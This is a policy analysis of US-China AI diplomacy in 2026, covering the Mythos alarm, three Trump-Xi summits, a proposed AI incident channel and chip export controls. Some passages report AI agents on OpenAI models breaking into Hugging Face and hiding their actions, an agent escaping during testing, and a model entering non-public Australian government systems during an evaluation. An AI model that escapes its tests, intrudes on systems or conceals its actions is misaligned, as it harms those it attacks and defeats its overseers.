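On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of some of the largest American banks to warn them about cybersecurity risks, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back until "our officials have figured everything out", according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI*.

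The Trump administration had shown little interest in AI safety talks until then, but Jake Sullivan said in May that this had "all changed in the past few weeks". Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). White House officials also told Laurie Chen of Reuters that systems like Mythos had made a channel with China essential. Officials preparing a summit have reason to exaggerate the urgency of its topics, but the administration also changed its domestic policy. Bessent recommended that the government review new models before their release, and the White House adopted the idea as a voluntary scheme. Some members of Congress were unconvinced, and Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that a channel with China would probably lead to theft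 of intellectual property.

China was interested in talks before Mythos. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, and at a security conference in Munich in February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks, according to AI Safety in China. Neither spoke for the government, but by Sullivan's account the Trump team had let the Geneva talks lapse. The main effect of Mythos that spring was therefore to end American reluctance. If China was already willing to attend, no concession is needed to explain its return to the talks.

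Mythos made institutions in China more anxious. Within two weeks Hong Kong's monetary authority was discussing the model with major banks and preparing a new framework for testing their defences, according to Murdoch and Ngui's *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks* (2026). Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos' threat to finance* (2026) reported that nearly 100 people from Chinese regulators, banks, brokerages and technology companies attended a seminar on 16 June about the risks Mythos posed to finance.

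ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translated comments from analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC. They explained that Chinese banks, energy companies and government offices rely heavily on open-source software and common operating systems in which Mythos had already found serious flaws. Members of Project Glasswing could learn of the flaws and fix them early, while Chinese companies had to find them on their own. Anthropic had also refused to give a Chinese think tank access to the model.

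People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that by August officials in Beijing also worried the United States might use Mythos as an offensive weapon, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. The officials were drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies in case the United States acted first.

Governments that fear criminal hackers have reason to warn each other, but they are more likely to keep what they know secret if they fear each other's hacking. Trump told reporters after the May summit that he had raised Chinese hacking with Xi, and added that "we spy like hell on them too", according to Defense One (2026). Neither government is likely to give up a tool that its own intelligence services want. They have more to gain from cooperating against hackers who work for neither of them.

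### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. Reuters reported that the agents ran on models from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, and tried to hide what they had done. According to an essay from Tsinghua University's international security centre (CISS), an OpenAI agent had reportedly escaped during testing.

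Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks in May, before the intrusion, so it cannot have caused them, but it may have affected what the United States wanted to discuss. By early September American officials hoped to cooperate with China on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. They had also floated the idea of American and Chinese AI companies policing themselves and sharing information to prevent such attacks, according to Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). China had not publicly set out its own agenda, which, as Tsinghua CISS complained, left the United States to shape much of the discussion.

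The incident also strengthened China's case for open models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told the UN Security Council in September that his team had first tried to defend itself with closed American models, but their safeguards blocked the work. The team used an open Chinese model instead, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The Tsinghua essay identifies the model's developer as Zhipu AI and treats the episode as proof that countries need to cooperate when AI fails unexpectedly.

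The same essay describes growing suspicion on both sides. China's national vulnerability database classified a flaw in Anthropic's Claude as a deliberate "backdoor", and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. American officials were considering extra security reviews for Chinese models. An alarming incident can thus lead governments to shut out each other's technology as easily as to talk.

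### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models depend on the measure used. The research group Epoch AI combines models' results on many tests into one score and uses it to measure how many months Chinese models trail the best American ones. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

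Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between the countries may have narrowed. But the comparison is between open and closed models, and China has closed models too.

Stanford University's AI Index, which measures the gap by the difference in scores, concluded in 2026 that it "has effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since early 2025. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the American lead fell from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 to 2.7 percent in March 2026, the figure the Fudan analysts cited.

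The Epoch and Stanford findings can both be right, since a lead of a few points may still take months to close. The Stanford figure also predates Mythos, and a general score can hide a wide gap in one ability, such as hacking.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model to date. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12. American companies have since released stronger models.

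China is further behind in computing power, although the evidence for this is less direct. In Stanford's 2026 figures, private investment in AI, much of which pays for chips and data centres, was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. This ratio of 23 to one overstates the difference because it excludes Chinese state funding. However, Chen reported that computing shortages forced many Chinese AI services to ration users' access in the spring of 2026. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that Mythos had impressed many Chinese technologists "to the point of despair", and that some leaders of Chinese laboratories had said they might never catch up.

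China may therefore see itself as nearly equal in the models people can use today but well behind in the means of building the next ones.

### Three predictions about relative power

One prediction is that a country that is behind will refuse limits until it catches up, because limits would hold it in second place. Sullivan's remark that Chinese officials see American proposals as "a trap" fits this prediction, as does an exchange described in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026). When an American visitor to Beijing mentioned that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build toward nuclear coordination, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

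The parity prediction is more hopeful. When two countries are about equal, each gives up about as much by accepting the same limit, and neither can expect to win by waiting. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements limiting long-range nuclear missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly matched the United States in these missiles.

Others expect a common danger to bring rivals together even when one is far ahead. Mark MacCarthy argues that Mythos confirms the need for the two countries to cooperate on reducing AI risks, and points out that the Cold War rivals worked together on verifying arms agreements. The early Cold War supports this prediction. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, when the Soviet arsenal was still much smaller than the American one.

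These predictions concern different kinds of agreement, so they conflict less than they seem to. A country that is behind can accept a hotline more easily than a cap on missiles, because a hotline restricts nobody's weapons.

### China's refusal to discuss nuclear limits

China's nuclear diplomacy offers a test, because China has long been far behind and outsiders can estimate by how much. In January 2026 it had about 620 warheads, roughly an eighth of the United States' 5,042, while Russia had 5,420, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported by Vesti.az (2026).

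China has consistently refused to negotiate over nuclear arsenals from a weaker position. In November 2025 the foreign ministry's Mao Ning called the demand that it join talks "unfair, unreasonable, and unfeasible", according to CCTV+'s *China-FM Briefing/Nuclear Arms Talk* (2025). Her colleague Lin Jian said in February 2026 that the capabilities of China, the US and Russia were "completely on different scales", as Zhang (2026) reported in *China calls arms control talks with US, Russia 'neither fair nor reasonable'*. Mao repeated the refusal on 16 October, Sputnik (2026) reported.

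China has been expanding its forces. In a November 2025 white paper, its government promised to keep them "at the minimum level required for national security", but American intelligence believed that China had put intercontinental missiles in a third of the silos at its new bases, according to Liang (2026), in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*.

This record supports the catch-up prediction, although China did accept the 1996 test ban while it was far behind. Trump told Fox News on 19 November 2026 that China would agree to stop building if the United States cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). If his account is accurate, China would again accept a limit while behind, since the United States would still have about five times as many warheads. But Trump's accounts of such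 talks can be too favourable. In May he said he had received "a very positive response" on denuclearisation in Beijing, though the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* noted that Foreign Minister Wang Yi's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control.

### The Shenzhen declaration

Later on 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin held the first summit of their three countries, in Shenzhen, and issued a declaration with four short points. In one of them, they reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and say they "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026).

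The declaration sets no date for the dialogue and does not mention negotiations to reduce arsenals. Putin acknowledged that it was unambitious and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The Arms Control Association noticed a possible change in Xi's published remarks, which left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it takes part in arms control. The omission does not mean that China has dropped the demand.

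Only five weeks separated Mao's October refusal from the declaration, and the balance of warheads cannot have changed much in that time. China was responding to a different request. It will talk with countries that have eight times as many warheads about how to avoid a nuclear war, but it will not yet negotiate over how many it may build. On the four levels of engagement, the declaration is a joint statement with a promise to attend talks.

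The shared-danger prediction explains why such a statement is acceptable to China, but not why it came in November 2026. Nuclear war was just as dangerous a year earlier, and the five recognised nuclear powers, including China, had already endorsed the sentence about nuclear war in January 2022. The occasion offered Xi prestige as host, and he used it to present the three countries as the main victors of the Second World War.

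Taiwan may also have mattered. Sputnik reported that China's embassy in Washington said in October that arms control talks were possible if the United States respected China's key interests. A large American arms package for Taiwan had stalled that autumn. Relief from chip restrictions is a poor explanation, because a new American restriction took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

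If China treats AI in the same way, it will agree to discuss accidents and criminal misuse well before it accepts a limit on what its companies may build. A freeze on today's capabilities would keep China behind, so the nuclear record suggests that it would refuse one. A cap on the computing power used to train a model, if set higher than Chinese companies can reach, would at first restrict only American companies. China might welcome such a cap, and the United States would have reason to refuse it.

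The nuclear record cannot test the parity prediction, because China has never been close to nuclear parity. AI will provide a better test, but the two governments may not agree on when they have become equal because, as Sullivan notes, algorithms are harder to count than warheads.

### China's own safety work

Some of China's growing interest in AI safety began before Mythos and has little to do with American policy. Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, has developed its own tests for extreme risks. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled his company's. In September 2024, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI safety framework as non-binding guidance for companies. A revision a year later added preventing loss of control to the framework's principles.

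China's leaders have changed their language too. In January 2026 Xi warned the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, about losing control of future technologies in general. In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he spoke of losing control of AI in particular. This was his first known reference to that risk, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech. Xi also called for new AI laws, systems to monitor risk and ways to respond to emergencies.

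Arcesati doubts that Xi meant what Western safety researchers mean by the phrase. In Chinese policy, "control" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published a day before the speech, used the idea broadly, to include preserving human judgement. The Western debate emphasises the risk of a superintelligent system threatening humanity's existence. The two governments could sign a statement about loss of control with different dangers in mind, much as they differed over the range of the M-11 missile in the 1990s.

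In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group attributes the new tone to China's technical progress. When Chinese models lagged, officials saw the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem and mainly regulated how companies used them. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, leaders discuss the risks more seriously. Lu adds that leaders want to look responsible to foreign customers, and that China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves.

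Lu's explanation resembles the parity prediction, but the cause may be simpler. A government has more to fear from AI when its own companies' models can do serious damage at home, however far ahead the Americans are. ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026) reports that by early April 2026 Chinese authorities had told state enterprises and government agencies, including the largest banks, to restrict OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, on office computers. They acted without American persuasion, to protect their own offices from a tool that Chinese companies and consumers had adopted enthusiastically.

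If China's government worries more about AI as Chinese models become more capable, better chips might make it more cooperative, because they would help Chinese companies build alarming models sooner. But the chips would also make those models more dangerous in the meantime.

Whatever its cause, the testing work has given China researchers who can compare test results in detail, which the foreign policy experts it sent to Geneva could not have done. Singer suggests that the two countries begin with methods of testing models for extreme risks, while withholding details that could help someone misuse the models.

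### Technology that China can withhold

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or research papers and offers simpler licensing for future open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

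The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, but commercial rivalry is at least as likely a motive. In July the Financial Times had reported that Beijing was consulting companies on how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technologies and start-ups, according to a headline listed by the Hoover Institution. Arcesati could not tell that month whether the talk of restrictions came from concern about safety or fear of leaking know-how.

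Whatever the motive, a government drafts such rules only when it thinks it has something worth withholding. In the 1990s, the United States supplied technology in return for Chinese restraint, and most proposals to trade chips for safety follow the same pattern. China could now also bargain with access to its own models. It could offer to keep the most dangerous ones from foreign criminals, or threaten to deny useful ones to foreign companies, as it has done with rare earths.

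The threat is weaker than the one over rare earths, because anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep using it, and American companies make good substitutes. The offer of restraint may be worth more, because neither government can recall a model that can hack as well as Mythos once a Chinese company publishes it. American officials therefore have a strong interest in how China licenses the next releases. But Xi recommitted China to open-source AI in his July speech. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that cheap open models give China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology, and strict licensing would give up some of that advantage.

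## Three Trump–Xi summits in 2026: an AI dialogue while chip rules tightened

By the time Donald Trump flew to Beijing in May 2026, alarm over Mythos had removed most American reluctance to discuss AI risk with China. He and Xi Jinping then met three times in six months, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and discussed AI each time. The Commerce Department moved to tighten its chip rules in June and again in November. If China had required relief on chips in exchange for safety talks, the talks should have stalled.

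### Beijing in May: an agreement to talk

Trump's state visit lasted from 13 to 15 May. Xi began the talks by asking whether the two countries could overcome the "Thucydides Trap", the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to go to war (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2026). Both governments afterwards used the phrase "strategic stability" but meant different things by it. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that the White House promoted a set of deals and China a doctrine.

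Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the first to mention government talks on AI. China confirmed them on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Guo said the two countries should work together to promote AI's development and improve its governance.

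This was little more than an agreement in principle. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the dialogue as an idea the two leaders discussed in May but did not formalise.

China agreed to the AI dialogue despite considerable American pressure. Around the time of Trump's visit, the United States sanctioned three Chinese firms for providing satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and several refineries for buying Iranian oil, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). China ordered its companies not to comply with the US sanctions. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors announced charges against a California mayor for illegally working for the Chinese government. These disputes are poor evidence that pressure works, because most of them had nothing to do with AI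 and the United States was not demanding AI talks in return for ending them.

### New York: AI joins the trade talks

Relations over AI worsened during the summer. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of another developer's model. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew what the firms were doing. Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation groundless.

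Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for AI development to slow down so that safety work could catch up. He argued that a slowdown would require cooperation with China, but also that a Chinese lead in AI would be gravely dangerous. Neither government liked the idea at first. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win the race, while Chinese officials and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

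Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met China's vice-premier for the economy, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September, four days before the leaders' talks in Washington. The Chinese account, published in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is almost entirely about trade and ends with the statement that the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

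Diplomats and security officials had led the 2024 talks in Geneva. In New York, the officials responsible for tariffs and the trade truce also discussed AI risk. These officials had direct access to both presidents, but their role also made it easier for either side to trade AI cooperation for something else.

Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States and China had established an AI dialogue and might hold the next meeting in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

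Analysts disagreed about how much trust such a system would need. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built", and that the governments could leave sensitive subjects such as distillation and AI weapons for later. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought an alert system could come first because both sides need only admit that they share some vulnerabilities. Sun's view fits Cold War history better, since the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline when they trusted each other very little.

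### Washington: two texts and two names for AI

On the morning of 24 September, before his talks with Xi, Trump wrote that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". "That is China's position also," he added, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Trump had recently started using "super intelligence", or SI, to mean all artificial intelligence, whereas researchers normally use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human.

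China's account of the talks does not support Trump's description of its position. Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’* that Xi told Trump the two countries could continue their AI dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) presented Xi as urging safeguards and Trump as resisting curbs. The roles had partly reversed since Geneva, where the Americans had pressed the Chinese to take the risks of advanced AI seriously. But Xi's proposals were general, and the most concrete idea under discussion, the alert system, was American.

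The White House published the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. The two are nearly identical on AI. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", another exchange in the autumn, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. After Geneva, by contrast, each government published its own account and left out the other's complaint. The close match suggests that officials negotiated the wording line by line, which puts the summit at the second of the four levels of engagement, agreeing to a joint statement.

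The American and Chinese texts still differ in a few places. In the American text the two countries "established" the dialogue, while in the Chinese text they agreed to establish it. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China promised it "in November 2026". Both governments call it the "next" exchange, so they apparently count an earlier conversation, probably the one in New York, as the first.

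The most visible difference is the name. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders had agreed to use that term, while the State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term, a polite response that did not commit China to using it.

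The disagreement over names is probably harmless as long as the United States uses "super intelligence" for all AI. If a later administration went back to the usual meaning, American officials might argue that "SI incident" covers only the most advanced systems, while Chinese officials had agreed to report incidents involving any AI.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon wrote that the dialogue must not be allowed to "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China, which wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, had not accepted any such limit.

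### How an incident channel would work

Sun says an incident channel would need designated points of contact, a way to classify incidents, and procedures for communicating in an emergency. He thinks its main use would be to clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.

Suppose an American laboratory loses control of an AI agent during a test, and the agent breaks into a Chinese bank. The laboratory would have to notice this and tell the US government. An American official would then check the event against an agreed severity scale. If it was serious enough, the official would notify a named counterpart in China, describing the system, what it was doing, and how to block it. Chinese officials could pass the technical details to the bank. They would also have a reason not to treat the intrusion as an American operation, at least until they knew more.

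A government that had hacked a Chinese bank on purpose could send the same message, claiming that a test had gone wrong. To be believed, the United States might have to hand over evidence such as the agent's activity records, which could reveal how its best models work. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, has suggested that the two countries begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Such exchanges would help each side judge whether a later warning was credible. Chan also warned that distrust could hinder even these exchanges.

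### What the two governments have not settled

The governments have not said who would staff the channel. Bessent and He negotiated it, but economic officials are unlikely to know how to respond to a runaway AI agent. Cybersecurity agencies would understand the technical details better, and foreign ministries have more experience managing crises. The two countries also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). If an AI system disrupted a power grid near a naval base, officials could lose time deciding which of the two channels to use.

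It is also unclear what a government must report. In New York, Bessent spoke of incidents that could threaten national security. The White House fact sheet refers only to "SI incidents" and does not define them. By November, Bessent was talking about "serious incidents" involving a country's own models. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was equally unclear what kind of notice each side would give.

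Whether the United States would have to tell China about recent incidents depends on the definition. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records. Because the model was American and the target Australian, a narrow rule would not require disclosure to China, but a broad one would, on the grounds that the next model to escape a test might reach a Chinese system. The July intrusion at Hugging Face raises the same problem, since an American company's models attacked another American company.

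A rule about each country's own models would also work poorly for China's open models. Once a Chinese company publishes a model, a criminal anywhere can download it and use it for an attack. The Chinese government might learn of the attack from the news and would have little to report.

The governments have also not agreed on what should happen after an alert. Nothing they have published requires the receiving side to answer within a set time or to refrain from retaliating. The sending side has not promised to shut down the system that caused the problem.

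Christopher LaRoche focused his criticism in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on these gaps, EconoTimes reported. He cited Cold War crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of what such communication can do. But he argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident deserves a notice and no common understanding of how to respond to one. A government could therefore mistake a technical failure for an attack even with the channel in place.

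LaRoche is right that a hotline without rules does little to prevent misreading, but the Cold War suggests that the rules can come later. The United States and the Soviet Union had a hotline for eight years before they agreed, in 1971, to notify each other of certain nuclear accidents, and it was worth having in the meantime. There may be less time to develop an AI channel, because models that can break into networks on their own already exist.

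China's record of answering slowly in a crisis is another problem. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's RSIS told Lim and Kok that both countries could easily set up a notification system, and that the real question was whether they would use it effectively. Lim and Kok also note that the proposal leaves out private companies. This is a serious omission, since a company will usually know about an incident first and may have commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet.

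If it worked, the channel would reach the third level of engagement, which is exchanging technical information or alerts. In September the two governments had only agreed to set it up.

### Shenzhen in November

Bessent set out American hopes for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare their best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This agenda was more ambitious than the September text and would have gone well beyond anything the delegations managed in Geneva. China's public summary of the arrangement listed neither subject.

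Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and talked for about an hour. Xi had welcomed Trump at the airport, which Ng reports he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Eight weeks earlier, Trump had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. Reuters reported that he now said he and Xi had agreed it was good to have guardrails for the technology.

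China's foreign ministry gave a similar but vaguer account. It said Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate in preventing AI security risks and to keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The ministry also said Trump had called for cooperation on "super intelligence", attributing the term to him. It did not describe any specific safety mechanism the leaders had agreed on. Trump told the wider gathering that he opposed global regulation of AI.

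It is unclear whether officials held the exchange due that month. By 17 November, two days before the leaders met, the governments had not announced a separate date. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange. That would satisfy the September text, but an hour in which the presidents also had to discuss trade, Iran and farm exports would leave no time to compare test methods.

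### Bessent's account of military decisions

The next day, Bessent made the largest claim about Shenzhen. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

If China confirmed the new understanding, it would go much further than the Lima statement of 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would cover drones, missiles and cyberattacks if they were part of a major operation. China would also have changed its position, since its account of Lima left out the American line on military AI.

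The Chinese account only partly supports Bessent's. Xi's call to keep AI under human control is compatible with what Bessent described, but Chinese officials use the same phrase about AI in general, so it may not refer to weapons. At Lima the two governments published almost the same sentence, but for Shenzhen the only evidence of the specific promise about military operations is what one American official said on television.

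Bessent's wording also shifted, from "any military decisions" to "major" actions and operations. A rule covering any decision would affect air defences that fire automatically at incoming missiles, which armed forces use because people react too slowly. If the rule covered only major operations, it would exempt these systems and restrict little that either country now does. He also did not say what counts as involvement, a weakness the promise shares with the Lima statement.

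The leaders could have put the principle in writing later that day, when they issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its contents as UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of officials from international courts, and nuclear war, but not AI. This may be because of Russia, which had resisted similar language on AI and nuclear weapons before Lima. Until China publishes its own version, the understanding on military decisions is best treated as a sign of what the two leaders discussed.

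### Talks that survived tighter chip rules

China protested against the American chip rules in June and November. The Commerce Department announced the November rule three days before the leaders met. It is not known whether Xi raised the rules with Trump in person. Bessent mentioned a "robust discussion" of trade without giving details. He also said that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy because Trump had taken a "very firm line", which suggests that someone had asked for better chips.

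The dialogue continued despite the tighter chip rules. China agreed to the incident channel three months after the June tightening, and Xi spoke in favour of coordination on AI safety three days after the November tightening. This is hard to reconcile with strict issue linkage, in which China refuses to discuss safety until the United States lifts its controls. Unnamed participants had attributed that position to China in Geneva.

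The November evidence is the weaker of the two. China was the host in Shenzhen and had spent months preparing, so cancelling over a rule published that week would have embarrassed it. It could more easily show displeasure later, by sending junior officials to the dialogue or by never naming its contact for the incident channel.

American chip policy was also lenient in some respects before the September summit. Licensed H200s were finally reaching China in some quantity that autumn, and the Commerce Department was still holding back from adding Chinese companies to the Entity List. An advocate of trading chips for safety could argue that China was responding to these favours, though the H200 licences probably earned little goodwill, because the Chinese government was itself blocking most of the chips.

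China may have had a simpler reason not to use the AI talks as leverage, which is that the United States did not value them enough. When China suspended climate and drug cooperation in 2022, it withheld something the Biden administration badly wanted. Trump, by contrast, had said publicly that he saw no need for new guardrails, so threatening to leave a dialogue he regarded as optional would not have changed his chip policy. China also had much stronger leverage in its rare earth licences. If that is why the talks survived, they might be more fragile under a president who cared more about AI safety.

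### Whether trade peace was the price

An obvious reply is that the United States did make concessions, though not on chips. *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (The News International, 2026) lists an extended trade truce and progress on mutual tariff cuts among the Washington summit's results, alongside the AI channel and a Chinese pledge to buy American coal. The United States was also still holding up its large arms package for Taiwan, and the Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, expected China to use the summit to seek a longer delay.

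The negotiations support this reply, since Bessent and He handled AI in the same meeting as tariffs, and the results appeared in the same documents. China may have seen the AI dialogue as another way to maintain the calm relationship that was bringing it lower tariffs, fewer sanctions and quiet over Taiwan. Geopolitechs had reached much the same conclusion about the Geneva talks.

There are reasons to doubt that China agreed to the AI terms strictly in exchange for US trade concessions. Its coal and farm purchases and its pause in rare earth controls already account for much of what it received on trade. The AI terms also required very little of China, which didn't need a large reward to attend a meeting or agree to a telephone line that isn't connected yet. Xi was asking for AI safeguards himself when Trump was not, and the summer's incidents gave China its own reasons to want a warning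 if an American model escaped.

Trade peace therefore looks more like a condition for these talks than a concession made to get them. It made the summits possible, and the summits gave officials their only deadline for agreeing on a text. Good relations were enough to bring China to the first two levels of engagement and to a promise of the third, but there is no sign that they brought it closer to accepting checks on what its companies build.

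Events may soon show how much the AI dialogue depends on the trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts see the new chip rules, the unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the truce. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with the tariff cuts and the truce's future still to settle. If the truce lapses and Chinese officials keep discussing AI incidents, trade peace was less important than it seemed. If they stop, the critics who say China joined the talks mainly in return for trade peace will have a much stronger case.

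## Allied controls on chips and chipmaking machines

The United States kept its AI dialogue with China while tightening its chip rules, but it needs other countries to make those rules work. American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes them, with fast memory mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. The factories depend on a handful of toolmakers. Several of the largest are American, but only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Tokyo Electron in Japan dominates the market for machines that coat silicon with light-sensitive chemicals. Malaysia and its neighbours host data centres where Chinese companies rent chips they cannot import. Any of these countries could give China a way round the American controls.

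### How the Netherlands and Japan joined in 2023

The October 2022 rules stopped American toolmakers from supplying China's advanced chip factories, while Dutch and Japanese firms could go on selling. American toolmakers complained that they would lose customers to foreign rivals with little effect on China. The Biden administration spent that winter asking Japan and the Netherlands to adopt their own limits. Biden hosted prime ministers Fumio Kishida of Japan and Mark Rutte of the Netherlands at the White House in January 2023, and officials from the three countries reached an understanding at the end of the month. They published no text, so outsiders can judge the agreement only by the rules that followed.

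Japan's rules took effect on 23 July 2023. They require a licence for 23 types of equipment and cover most stages of chipmaking, including cleaning, coating, etching and inspection. The shorter Dutch list, in force from 1 September, covered ASML's newer immersion lithography machines and some machines that deposit thin films.

The immersion machines matter because they are the best China can get. ASML's top machines use extreme ultraviolet light, which draws the finest lines, and the Dutch government has never let the company ship one to China. Immersion machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength, and pass it through a film of water to sharpen the image. A factory can still make fairly advanced chips with them by exposing the same layer several times. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC used this method to make the chip for a Huawei phone that went on sale in August 2023.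 The Dutch rules left out an older immersion model that could do similar work.

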